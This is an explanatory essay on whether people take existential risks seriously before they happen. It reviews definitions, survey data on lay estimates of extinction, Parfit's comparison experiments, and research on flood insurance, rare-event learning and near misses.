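# Existential risk before the event: must a catastrophe happen before it is taken seriously?

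## What does it mean to take an existential catastrophe seriously before it happens?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. An existential risk is the possibility of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the second term in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, for dangers that threaten all of humanity and allow no recovery. The usual candidates are nuclear war, the impact of a large asteroid or comet, an engineered pandemic, and an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. No existential catastrophe has happened yet, which makes prevention harder, because people learn to manage most dangers by experiencing them first.

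According to Bostrom, trial and error with hazards such as poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes, epidemics and world wars shaped human attitudes to risk. Existential risks leave no room for trial and error. He also suspected that people would find them hard to take seriously "simply because we have never yet witnessed such disasters". Others go further and claim that people believe in a catastrophe and appreciate its impact only once it has happened. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy made this claim the starting point of an argument about prevention. If they are right, warnings about extinction are nearly useless, because nobody will believe them in time. But this view combines several claims, and some could easily be true while others are false.

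### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

Human extinction, the easiest term to define, means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. An asteroid impact that killed everybody would count as extinction, but one that killed billions and left some survivors would not.

Extinction and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only from the heat death of the universe, and that an extinction as late as physics permits would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision. The catastrophe is dying out early. An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to kill everyone. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, include a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. People would go on living under it, but humanity would have lost most of what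 it might have become.

A global catastrophe does enormous damage across the world but allows humanity to recover. Grey and Segerie draw the line at roughly 10% of the world's population affected, and one of their examples is the influenza pandemic of 1918, which by their figure killed 50 to 100 million people. (Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, puts the toll at 25 to 50 million. Either figure is well under a tenth of the people then alive, so the example only fits if "affected" takes in the sick as well as the dead.)

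Civilisational collapse is the loss of the institutions and technology that sustain a complex society. Bostrom's example is an all-out nuclear war whose survivors end up living as people did in the Stone Age. The collapse is a global catastrophe if their descendants rebuild, even after many centuries, but an existential one if the ability to rebuild is lost for good.

In a typical disaster scenario, one system fails and brings down another, governments lose control, and humanity dies out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides such scenarios into steps: something goes wrong, it has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival or recovery fails as well. Each step needs its own evidence. The paper is about AI, but the reasoning applies to any hazard. A financial crash,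 a communications failure or a regional war does not by itself kill everyone, because people live in many different places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt.

The last step matters so much that Sienicki and Sienicki give it a separate term in their arithmetic:

P(existential outcome by way of a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Here Q is the probability that humanity, once the catastrophe has happened, still avoids every permanent loss. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of occurring. If Q is 95%, the existential risk by this route is 0.5%. If Q is only 50%, the risk is 5%, ten times as high, though the catastrophe is equally likely. The risk therefore depends heavily on civilisation's fragility, meaning how easily a shock would cause it to collapse and how unlikely recovery would then be. Evidence on that is hard to find. The formula leaves out permanent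 losses that happen without a catastrophe, for instance if people gradually handed over control of their institutions and could never regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for such losses.

### What counts as a precedent

An unprecedented risk is the risk of a kind of event that nobody has observed. But whether an event has a precedent depends on how we describe it. A pandemic that kills everyone has many precedents if we describe it only as a pandemic, because influenza, smallpox and plague have all struck many times. It has very few, the best known being the Black Death, if we describe it as a pandemic that kills a large share of a continent's people, and none if we describe it as an extinction by pandemic. Similarly, nuclear war has a precedent if we mean dropping atomic bombs on cities, but none if we mean an all-out exchange between two large arsenals.

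All of these descriptions are accurate, so a speaker can make almost any danger look familiar or unprecedented by choosing among them. The useful test is whether the earlier event had the feature that would make the new one existential. We can learn a great deal from past epidemics about how diseases spread and how governments respond, but much less about whether a disease could reach and kill every isolated population on Earth, as it would have to do to cause extinction.

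Existential catastrophe has precedents on a smaller scale. Bostrom classes genocide as a "local terminal" event, one that destroys a people rather than the species, and notes that several Indian nations met this fate. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the whole scheme because it excludes genocide from existential risk by definition and moves the worst violence in history into a lesser category. This seems unfair as a complaint about the definition, since Bostrom says outright that a risk humanity can endure may still be horrible and unacceptable. It is a better complaint about the word "unprecedented", because whole peoples have permanently lost everything, which gives humans some experience of terminal loss, though not as a species.

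### Who would be left to learn

Survivors of a collapse can see what they lost, remember who warned them, recognize that they were wrong, and perhaps rebuild differently. Extinction leaves nobody to do any of this, so if people will believe in it only after it happens, in most cases they will never believe in it. The exception is a slow extinction, such as one caused by a plague or a loss of fertility over several generations, in which the last people alive would understand their situation but could do nothing about it.

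Grey and Segerie conclude that learning from an existential failure is impossible by definition. That is true of extinction, but a little too strong for the other cases. People living under a regime that could not be removed could still learn exactly which mistakes had led to it, though they couldn't use the lesson.

Survivors of a collapse could also see that civilisation had gone without knowing whether the loss was permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a failure to recover by some particular date does not prove that recovery will never come. Somebody living among the ruins two hundred years later would know about hunger and lost knowledge, but couldn't tell a permanent loss from a very long interruption. Survivors can learn from experience how bad a collapse is to live through, but they would have to infer its permanence, which is what makes it existential, from other evidence,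 just as people must before the event.

### How the idea of extinction arose

In ancient stories about the end of the world, the end has a moral meaning and something of value survives: the gods, an afterlife, or a world reborn. The secular idea of extinction, in which humans vanish for good and the universe carries on, is much younger. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan traces it to the eighteenth century in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from his book *X-Risk*. Plato wrote of cataclysms that wiped out earlier humanities, but only as part of an eternal cycle. Even after astronomers accepted that planets could perish, most thinkers assumed that the universe was full of humanlike beings, or that humans would evolve again. In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to hit the Earth, and in the same decade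 Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were to perish, the human species would disappear irreversibly. By 1800 the naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic kills off humanity while the rest of nature continues. Extinction became a policy question only around 1950, because of nuclear weapons.

Moynihan tells this as a story of intellectual progress. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against Extinction* calls the book "wildly Panglossian" and compares its optimism to that of Silicon Valley, but the dates are useful even if that criticism is fair. D'Holbach and his contemporaries inferred from astronomy and geology that humans could go extinct, and later writers also had the bones of vanished animals as evidence. People could therefore believe human extinction was *possible* before it happened.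 But nearly two centuries passed before anyone treated it as a matter for governments, and by then atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities.

### Three ways of taking a risk seriously

Taking a risk seriously can mean judging it likely, appreciating how bad the outcome would be, or wanting to spend money and effort on preventing it. People often do one of these without the others. Someone may think a nuclear war quite probable and be unconcerned, or be horrified by the thought of an asteroid impact while correctly considering it very unlikely. Researchers should therefore ask about each separately, as Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) did with people in the United States and China in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*.

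Expected value theory is a standard theory of how the three ought to fit together. Under it, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is then better than a certainty of saving one. By the same reasoning, a small probability of extinction can deserve a very high priority if extinction is bad enough and people can do something about it. Coleman and colleagues use the theory as a benchmark and do not assume that ordinary people think this way.

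For judged likelihood, the claim would be that people treat the probability of an existential catastrophe as zero or nearly so until it happens, whatever the evidence. Estimates that stayed near zero when people learned of good evidence, and jumped only after a disaster, would support it. Substantial estimates from people who had never seen such a disaster would count against it, especially if those estimates changed with the evidence. A worry can be reasonable even if the disaster never comes. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because a decision has to rest on what people know when they make it.

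The usual psychological reason for expecting estimates near zero is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described it as one of three mental short cuts for estimating probabilities. Queen Mary University of London gives the example of a person who has just witnessed a car accident and, for a while, thinks they are more likely to have one. The roads are no more dangerous than before, but an accident is easier to picture. The short cut usually makes sense because common things tend to be easier to recall. In a later note on their paper, Tversky and Kahneman called such heuristics economical and usually effective, but they also lead to predictable mistakes. Yudkowsky cites a 1979 study that counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that errors in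 people's probability judgements correlated strongly, at 0.85 and 0.89, with the papers' selective reporting.

People cannot recall examples of an event that has never happened, so the availability heuristic would seem to push its judged likelihood towards zero. Yudkowsky quotes a 1962 study of flooding that blamed weak precautions on people's inability "to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because fictional examples can also come to mind easily, and novels and films have vividly depicted human extinction since Mary Shelley's time. For somebody who has read or seen enough of them, the heuristic could push the estimate up.

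If taking an existential catastrophe seriously means grasping its severity, the claim would be that nobody can appreciate how bad one is before living through it. Evidence for this would be that people's reactions barely changed as the number of dead rose from millions to everyone, or did not depend on whether the loss was permanent. Evidence against it would be that people told these cases apart and could give reasons, such as the loss of all later generations. Yudkowsky suspects that the claim is partly right. The worst catastrophes on record killed tens of millions, and he thinks that talk of extinction sets off a different mode of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. He bases this on conversations rather than an experiment, and such remarks may reflect a view about value rather than a lack of imagination. On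 some ethical theories, extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering, so a person who accepts one of them may understand clearly what a painless extinction would involve and still not consider it a great evil.

If taking a catastrophe seriously means making its prevention a priority, the claim would be that people and governments will not pay for prevention until the catastrophe has happened. Budgets and laws that appeared only after disasters would support this claim, and costly action against a danger that had never materialised would count against it. Moynihan's timeline has one example against the claim and one for it. NASA took on asteroid tracking in the 1990s, though no asteroid had threatened humanity in recorded history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but work on the bomb continued.

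Priority is also the hardest of the three to interpret, because a small budget is only weak evidence that anyone disbelieves the warning. Bostrom notes that reducing existential risk is a global public good. Everybody benefits from it, whoever pays, so each country has a reason to let the others pay. A government could accept the experts' estimate of the probability, fully understand what extinction would mean, and still spend very little.

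## How likely and how important do people think human extinction is?

When researchers ask people for the percentage chance of human extinction, the typical answer is well above zero, which suggests that people can believe in extinction before it happens. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans in July 2022 and 143 people in China in February 2023. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within roughly a century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The researchers had expected the Chinese estimate to be lower. It was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second American sample, of 251 people in March 2024, gave similar answers, and in all three samples about three quarters of people put the chance at 1% or higher. The averages were well above the medians, between 15% and 23%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

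Another American survey, *Public opinion about existential risk*, asked 395 people how likely human extinction is in the next 50, 100 and 500 years. The median answers were 1%, 5% and 20%. A constant risk of 5% per century would give a total risk of about 23% over five centuries, so at least the 100-year and 500-year medians are roughly consistent.

Estimates can also change without any disaster. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk where Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after. The median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60% bracket to 60–80%. Of the 15 people who had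 known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience was self-selected, and some may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who was also running the survey. The results are still evidence that an hour of argument can change people's stated estimates.

### Top priority in isolation, sixth on a list

In the July 2022 sample, 62.7% agreed that governments and society should prioritize preventing human extinction above everything else. The median participant guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on this and thought it should spend 11%. Nearly all participants (92.4%) believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

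Participants in the March 2024 sample ranked eight issues by importance. Healthcare came first, with an average rank of 2.63, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Extinction came sixth, at 5.32, ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

The simplest explanation is that the first question doesn't ask people to give anything up. Someone who agrees that preventing extinction should come first might also agree that healthcare should, and has to choose between them only when asked to rank them. Other polls that ask about extinction on its own have the same problem. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is a weaker statement than saying that preventing extinction should come first, and people can likewise agree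 with it without giving anything up.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Among the 185 Americans, 71.4% gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the likelihood, which implies that preventing extinction should *not* currently be the top priority. Yet 62.7% of the same people had said that it should be, so at least a third of the sample took both positions. People who agreed with the isolated statement seem to have meant that extinction matters a great deal, rather than to have given a considered view about what should come first.

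The low rank is also somewhat uncertain. Individual ranks varied more than if they had been spread evenly from first to last, so many participants must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, and the average of 5.32 describes few of them well. Extinction also does better in some comparisons. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether funding work to prevent extinction was more or less important than funding areas such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.43 on a seven-point scale, leaning toward preventing extinction. Most of that survey was about extinction, which may have put the subject uppermost in people's minds.

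### Two attempts to change priorities

If people set priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would have to be to become the top priority, lowering that threshold should make them give it more priority. Coleman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Americans in January 2023. One group considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The other group answered only the question about the world. The city question was meant to make people notice how much more was at stake when the risk was to the whole world.

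The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in the first group and 20% in the second, so the manipulation worked. Both groups then chose how to divide limited resources between extinction and five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour extinction). The groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because few people crossed their threshold. The share whose threshold exceeded their own estimate fell from 75.1% to 62.7%, so only about one person in eight moved from "not likely enough" to "likely enough". If each of those people had moved a full point towards extinction, the average would have risen by about 0.12, roughly the difference that the researchers observed and could not distinguish from chance. The experiment counts against the idea that everyone's priorities move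 smoothly with their thresholds. It can't rule out a change among the few who crossed their threshold, and Coleman and colleagues say that people may still rely partly on such beliefs.

In March 2023 the researchers instead taught some of a sample of 568 Americans to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. The training took 10 to 15 minutes and used examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Of those trained, 85.4% got at least two of the three practice questions right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction, but the trained group's priorities were almost identical to the untrained group's (−0.69 against −0.68), and so were its thresholds.

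Perhaps the participants could not apply the lesson to a new subject, already reasoned in roughly this way, or had fixed priorities that no calculation would change. Under the first two explanations, priorities may still depend on probabilities. But the training had one effect that nobody had predicted. The median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was 5% among trained participants and 12% among untrained ones. The lower estimate should have made extinction a lower priority for the trained participants, but it didn't.

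The untrained group in this experiment also leaned against extinction, at −0.68, while the corresponding group two months earlier had leaned towards it, at 0.54 on the same scale. The difference between these two groups is much bigger than the difference either experiment produced. Something other than the stated probabilities probably determines these answers.

The answers are hard to defend in terms of expected value. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, without counting anybody not yet born. It isn't obvious why the risk should have to reach 30% before it becomes the highest priority. Many people may think they owe more to those suffering now than to those who might die later, a possibility Coleman and colleagues did not examine closely. People may also believe that the risk can be reduced in principle but doubt that anyone knows how to spend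 the money well.

### Is losing everyone much worse than losing most people?

People might also give a low priority to preventing extinction because they fail to grasp what it would mean. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody should agree that peace is the best of these outcomes and extinction the worst, but Parfit asked whether the greater difference is between peace and 99% or between 99% and 100%. He expected most people to choose the first, but he chose the second because only extinction would also destroy humanity's entire future.

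Schubert and colleagues turned this into an experiment, in a series of studies with a reported 2,507 participants. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", since peace has pleasant associations, and left the kind of catastrophe open. They also lowered the share of people killed in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. Those who chose the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying count as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

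Let *N* be the badness of everyone alive dying, and *F* the badness of losing all later generations. If every death counts equally and humanity recovers from the catastrophe that kills 80%, the first difference is 0.8*N* and the second is 0.2*N* + *F*. The second is greater if *F* is more than 0.6*N*, meaning that losing all later generations is worse than the deaths of 60% of the people now alive. With Parfit's original 99%, it would have to be worse than the deaths of 98%. Changing the figure to 80% therefore makes it easier to find extinction uniquely bad, but most people still did not.

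Four other groups read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. In the fourth, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or depression. The Oxford students saw only two of the versions. The percentages who found extinction uniquely bad were as follows.

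| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims, and have more attention left for the extinction of the species when the catastrophe kills fewer people or kills animals they feel less sympathy for.

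The reminder is the most informative of the four. It gave participants no information they couldn't have worked out themselves, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. It also made people somewhat less likely to give the expected ranking, and those who didn't give it were left out of the count, but the share still doubles, from 19% to 39%, when everyone in the British sample is included. Some participants may have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted. The utopia version differs because it changes the facts. A person who thinks the future will be about as good as the present, as the average American in the first study did, could consistently answer it and the original question differently.

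Among participants who read the reminder, half the British and most of the Americans still thought the first difference was greater. Some of them may have understood the question and cared more about existing people than about possible future people. Schubert and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to call extinction uniquely bad, but the effect was modest, and reflective people can also be wrong about ethics. They also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who read the original version, without the reminder, and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

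### Does extinction trigger a different mode of thinking?

Yudkowsky had heard people make odd remarks about extinction, and he suggested that they put it in a "separate magisterium", along with myths and films, where deaths no longer seem bad. In 2008 nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk, and he thought somebody should. The two sets of studies above are such experiments, and their results mostly count against his suggestion.

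In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about two thirds of each sample said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and between 6% and 9% said it would be good. People who remark that humanity may not deserve to survive therefore seem to be a small minority. A larger group, between 21% and 27%, called extinction neither good nor bad. Some of them may be showing the detachment that Yudkowsky noticed, though others could have philosophical reasons for that answer. The evidence fits his proposed mechanism less well, which is that deaths stop mattering to people once the subject is extinction. Schubert and colleagues found people so concerned with the victims that they neglected everything else.

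The experiments Yudkowsky cites are on a better-documented effect called scope neglect, in which people's willingness to pay for a solution hardly changes with the size of the problem. In one, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. People respond a little more to scale when human lives are at stake. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people, people would pay four times as much, $15.23 instead of $3.78.

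The usual explanation, from Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, is that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil, and that this picture largely determines how much they say they would pay. A rival explanation is that people set aside some amount for "the environment" and offer it in response to any environmental question.

Scope neglect can't explain the answers to Parfit's comparison. Someone who multiplied perfectly but counted only the deaths of people now alive would choose the first difference, because 80 is more than 20, and most participants chose it too. They left out the future, an omission that a short reminder partly corrects.

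It fits the work on priorities much better. Thinking about one city first halved the threshold for extinction, which suggests that people asked only about the whole world had not taken in how many more lives were at stake. One explanation Coleman and colleagues offer for their results is that people's priorities are relatively fixed whatever they believe about probability. This resembles the idea of a fixed sum for the environment. The bird experiments also measured what people would pay, which is closer to priority than to a judgement of how bad something is.

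### How solid is the 5% figure?

There is good reason not to take the probabilities above at face value. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, surveyed 912 college graduates and got a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100, the same as in the American samples above. It then asked people from the same sample again in a different format. They saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median estimate for extinction was 1 in 15 million.

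Respondents' estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The lower estimate makes extinction fifty times less likely than being killed by lightning. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about its report, one reader blamed anchoring, people's tendency to give answers close to numbers they have just seen or already have in mind. A percentage scale suggests numbers between 1 and 99. Another reader thought a list full of tiny probabilities would anchor people even more strongly. A further survey could separate the two effects by showing one group the same examples as percentages and another group a list of odds with no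 tiny probabilities.

There are independent reasons to distrust both formats. On a scale that stops at zero, anyone whose true estimate is very small has far more room to err upwards than downwards, which pushes estimates of rare events up. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this the end-of-scale effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), percentages work poorly below 1% because they need decimals, but some readers of "1 in X" figures take the larger number for the larger risk, and so think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A few of the people who wrote a very large X may therefore have meant that the danger was high.

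Surveys disagree even when they use percentages. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of around 15% among Americans for extinction by 2100 from AI alone, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is hard to reconcile with a 5% estimate for all causes, since one cause can't be more likely than all causes together. The Harvard audience chose from seven brackets, and the lowest was "under 5%", which covers both 4% and 1 in 15 million.

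Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study that asked people *when* humanity will die out. Only 3.1% of participants named a time within the next 100 years. Those answers are consistent with a 5% estimate of the chance of extinction this century, because someone who thinks humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the century should name a later date.

None of this shows that the lower figure is right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which people with much more practice gave medians of 6% (experts) and 1% (superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records). But these figures are uncertain too. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability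 domains."

### Likelihood, severity or priority

The choice of format affects how we explain people's low ranking of extinction. If they really believe it has a 5% chance, their ranking neglects 400 million expected deaths. If they really believe the chance is 1 in 15 million, the expected number of deaths is about 530 over the rest of the century, and putting healthcare first is quite sensible. In that case, they disagree with experts only about how likely extinction is.

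Most people probably hold neither belief. They think extinction is possible but unlikely, and they produce a number when a researcher asks for one. That would explain why changing the format can change the number by a factor of 750,000, and why the expected value training could more than halve it without changing their priorities.

People who argue about extinction professionally seem to disagree mainly about how likely it is, at least when the threat is AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mostly over forecasts and what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether humanity could recover from AI's failures.

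The general public falls short mainly in how much priority it gives extinction. Most people already say that extinction would be bad, and a few sentences about the future are enough to make many more of them see it as uniquely bad. Their estimates of its likelihood are too unstable to show that they underestimate the risk. But researchers have not managed to change how people rank extinction against other issues, either by enlarging the stakes or by teaching people to calculate. An actual disaster probably wouldn't be enough to change this either, judging by the ranking of the eight issues, in which car crashes came last even though they happen every day and nobody doubts them.

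## Does living through a disaster make people take the next one seriously?

Floods, hurricanes and epidemics recur, so researchers can study whether people who have lived through one prepare better for the next. They can't do this for human extinction, because nobody would survive it.

The geographer Robert Kates did some of the earliest work of this kind in a 1962 flood study, which Yudkowsky quotes. Kates interviewed home and business owners on the flood plain of LaFollette, Tennessee, where a major flood had struck in 1950, and concluded that such people were "prisoners of their experience". They could picture another flood like the recent ones, but nothing much larger. Their precautions also lapsed. Travis, in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, retells how several business owners stocked sandbags just after a flood, gradually got rid of the sand but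 saved the bags, and in the end weren't sure where the bags were.

Experts also had trouble estimating large floods. Kates found that one calculation put the thousand-year flood on the local creek at about one and a half times another source's "maximum probable flood". Travis says engineers preferred to deny the uncertainty, much as residents preferred to deny the risk.

Still, Kates found places where people had learned. In Aurora, Indiana, and Darlington, Wisconsin, most of the people he asked were sure that more floods would come. People in Aurora had installed pumps and valves and arranged to move their goods higher up, and Darlington had a local warning system. In Watkins Glen, New York, and Desert Hot Springs, California, people thought floods unlikely and had done little or nothing to prepare. Kates concluded that elaborate precautions develop through repeated experience, which is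 possible only if disasters recur fairly often and the town survives them.

### Nine years of flood insurance

Ordinary home insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. A flood doesn't change the price of these policies, so if more people buy them afterwards, the most likely reason is that they now think another flood is more probable.

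Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used flood insurance purchases to measure how beliefs changed after large regional floods in the United States between 1990 and 2007. The number of policies per person in the affected communities rose by 8% in the year of a flood, peaked the next year at 9% above its earlier level, and then steadily declined. After nine years the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), which covers three decades in the state of Georgia, also found that a recent flood increases purchases but that the effect fades quickly.

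These percentages are relative to the number of policies people already had. If 20 homes in every 100 had flood insurance beforehand, about 22 would have it at the peak. So most uninsured people stayed uninsured after their town flooded.

Even this small increase is hard to justify, because most American communities have detailed maps and decades of flood records, so one more flood adds very little information. Gallagher simulated how homeowners would revise their beliefs if they took fifty years of floods into account, but could not reproduce the spike and decline in purchases. Homeowners seem to give recent floods too much weight and old ones too little. They responded just as strongly to less costly floods as to more costly ones, and when a second flood hit the same community, purchases rose and fell again in the same way.

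People also responded to floods they had only seen on television. In communities that escaped the flood but shared a local television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much, and the effect lasted six years. Once Gallagher accounted for television, being near the flood made little further difference. Viewers reacted just as strongly when the flooded place had a different flood history from their own. This looks like the availability heuristic, and it means people can act on a disaster without living through it, though the effect is weaker.

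Purchases may have declined because residents forgot the flood, or because they moved away and were replaced by people who never saw it. Purchases fell back quickly in growing communities but stayed close to the higher level in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers are part of the explanation. However, counties where many people moved in did not differ significantly from those where few did. If newcomers are the main cause, the people who lived through the flood may have continued to take the risk seriously even as purchases in the town as a whole fell. The distinction hardly matters for a disaster that strikes once in several generations, because the people who lived through the last one will have died before the next.

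(Not buying the insurance isn't always a mistake. Most homeowners pay 30–40% more than the government's own estimate of expected damage, so a family that could absorb the loss might reasonably do without.)

### Why experience misses rare events

Part of the trouble is that people can easily go a long time without seeing a rare event. If an event has probability *p* each time, the chance of never seeing it in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 2% event and twenty tries, that is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about two people in three never see it. A flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 74% chance of not occurring in thirty years. A resident would have to stay for 299 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

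People who do see the event also get the wrong idea of how common it is. Someone who sees a 2% event once in twenty tries has seen it 5% of the time, which is two and a half times the true rate. The observed frequency averages 2% across everyone, but no individual can get 2% by counting, because 2% of twenty tries is less than one event. Personal experience of rare events therefore leaves most people too relaxed and a few too worried.

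*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, a 2004 paper by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, showed how learning about a risk from experience rather than from a description affects decisions. In the experiment, 100 students in Haifa chose between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read a description of each gamble with its odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome each time, before choosing which to play for real.

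One of the choices is much like buying insurance. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. In general, the students chose as if they gave rare events too much weight when they had read about them and too little when they had learned from experience. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

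The students who learned by sampling pressed the two buttons a median of only 15 times in total. In another problem, one button gave 32 points 10% of the time, and 18 of the 25 students never saw those points. The median student had pressed that button seven times. If everyone had pressed it exactly seven times, about 12 students would have missed them on average, so some combination of bad luck and stopping early raised the number to 18.

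Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people who learn from experience underweight rare events. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that people simply see rare events less often than the true odds imply. Barron and Ursino argue that people also underweight the rare events they have seen. A good set of historical records should largely solve the problem if Fox and Hadar are right, but not if Barron and Ursino are, because even people who know how often floods have struck will then act as though the next one were less likely than that. Either way, the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on stated odds is well established. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report that it averages 18.7 percentage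 points when people choose between a risky option and a safe one, and 7 points when both are risky.

These results count against the claim that people believe in a catastrophe only once it happens. Everything anyone knows about human extinction comes from description, and in these experiments students gave rare events more weight when they read the odds than when they learned from experience. The comparison is imperfect, because the students had odds they could trust, and nobody can supply those for extinction. People who read warnings about extinction also have a lifetime of experience in which it has never occurred, like a student who reads the odds and then presses the button for years without seeing the rare outcome. The experiments tested description and experience separately, so they don't show which would have more influence on someone who had both.

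### Near misses

A near miss, such as a hurricane that turns away at the last moment or a bomb that fails to go off, is a warning that does almost no harm, but people often treat it as reassurance.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) that hearing about earlier near misses can make people underestimate a hazard's risk and so prepare less for it. Newswise reports that professional risk experts showed the effect as well as the general public. In terms of the button experiment, people count the near miss as one more try on which nothing happened, even though the hurricane came close and missed only by luck.

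People seem more likely to treat a near miss as a warning if they remember it causing some harm. The same three researchers later found that people make riskier decisions when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract that Schneier quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. In a further hurricane experiment, people who heard about an earlier storm that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than either people who heard nothing about earlier storms or people who heard about a near miss with some memorable bad consequence.

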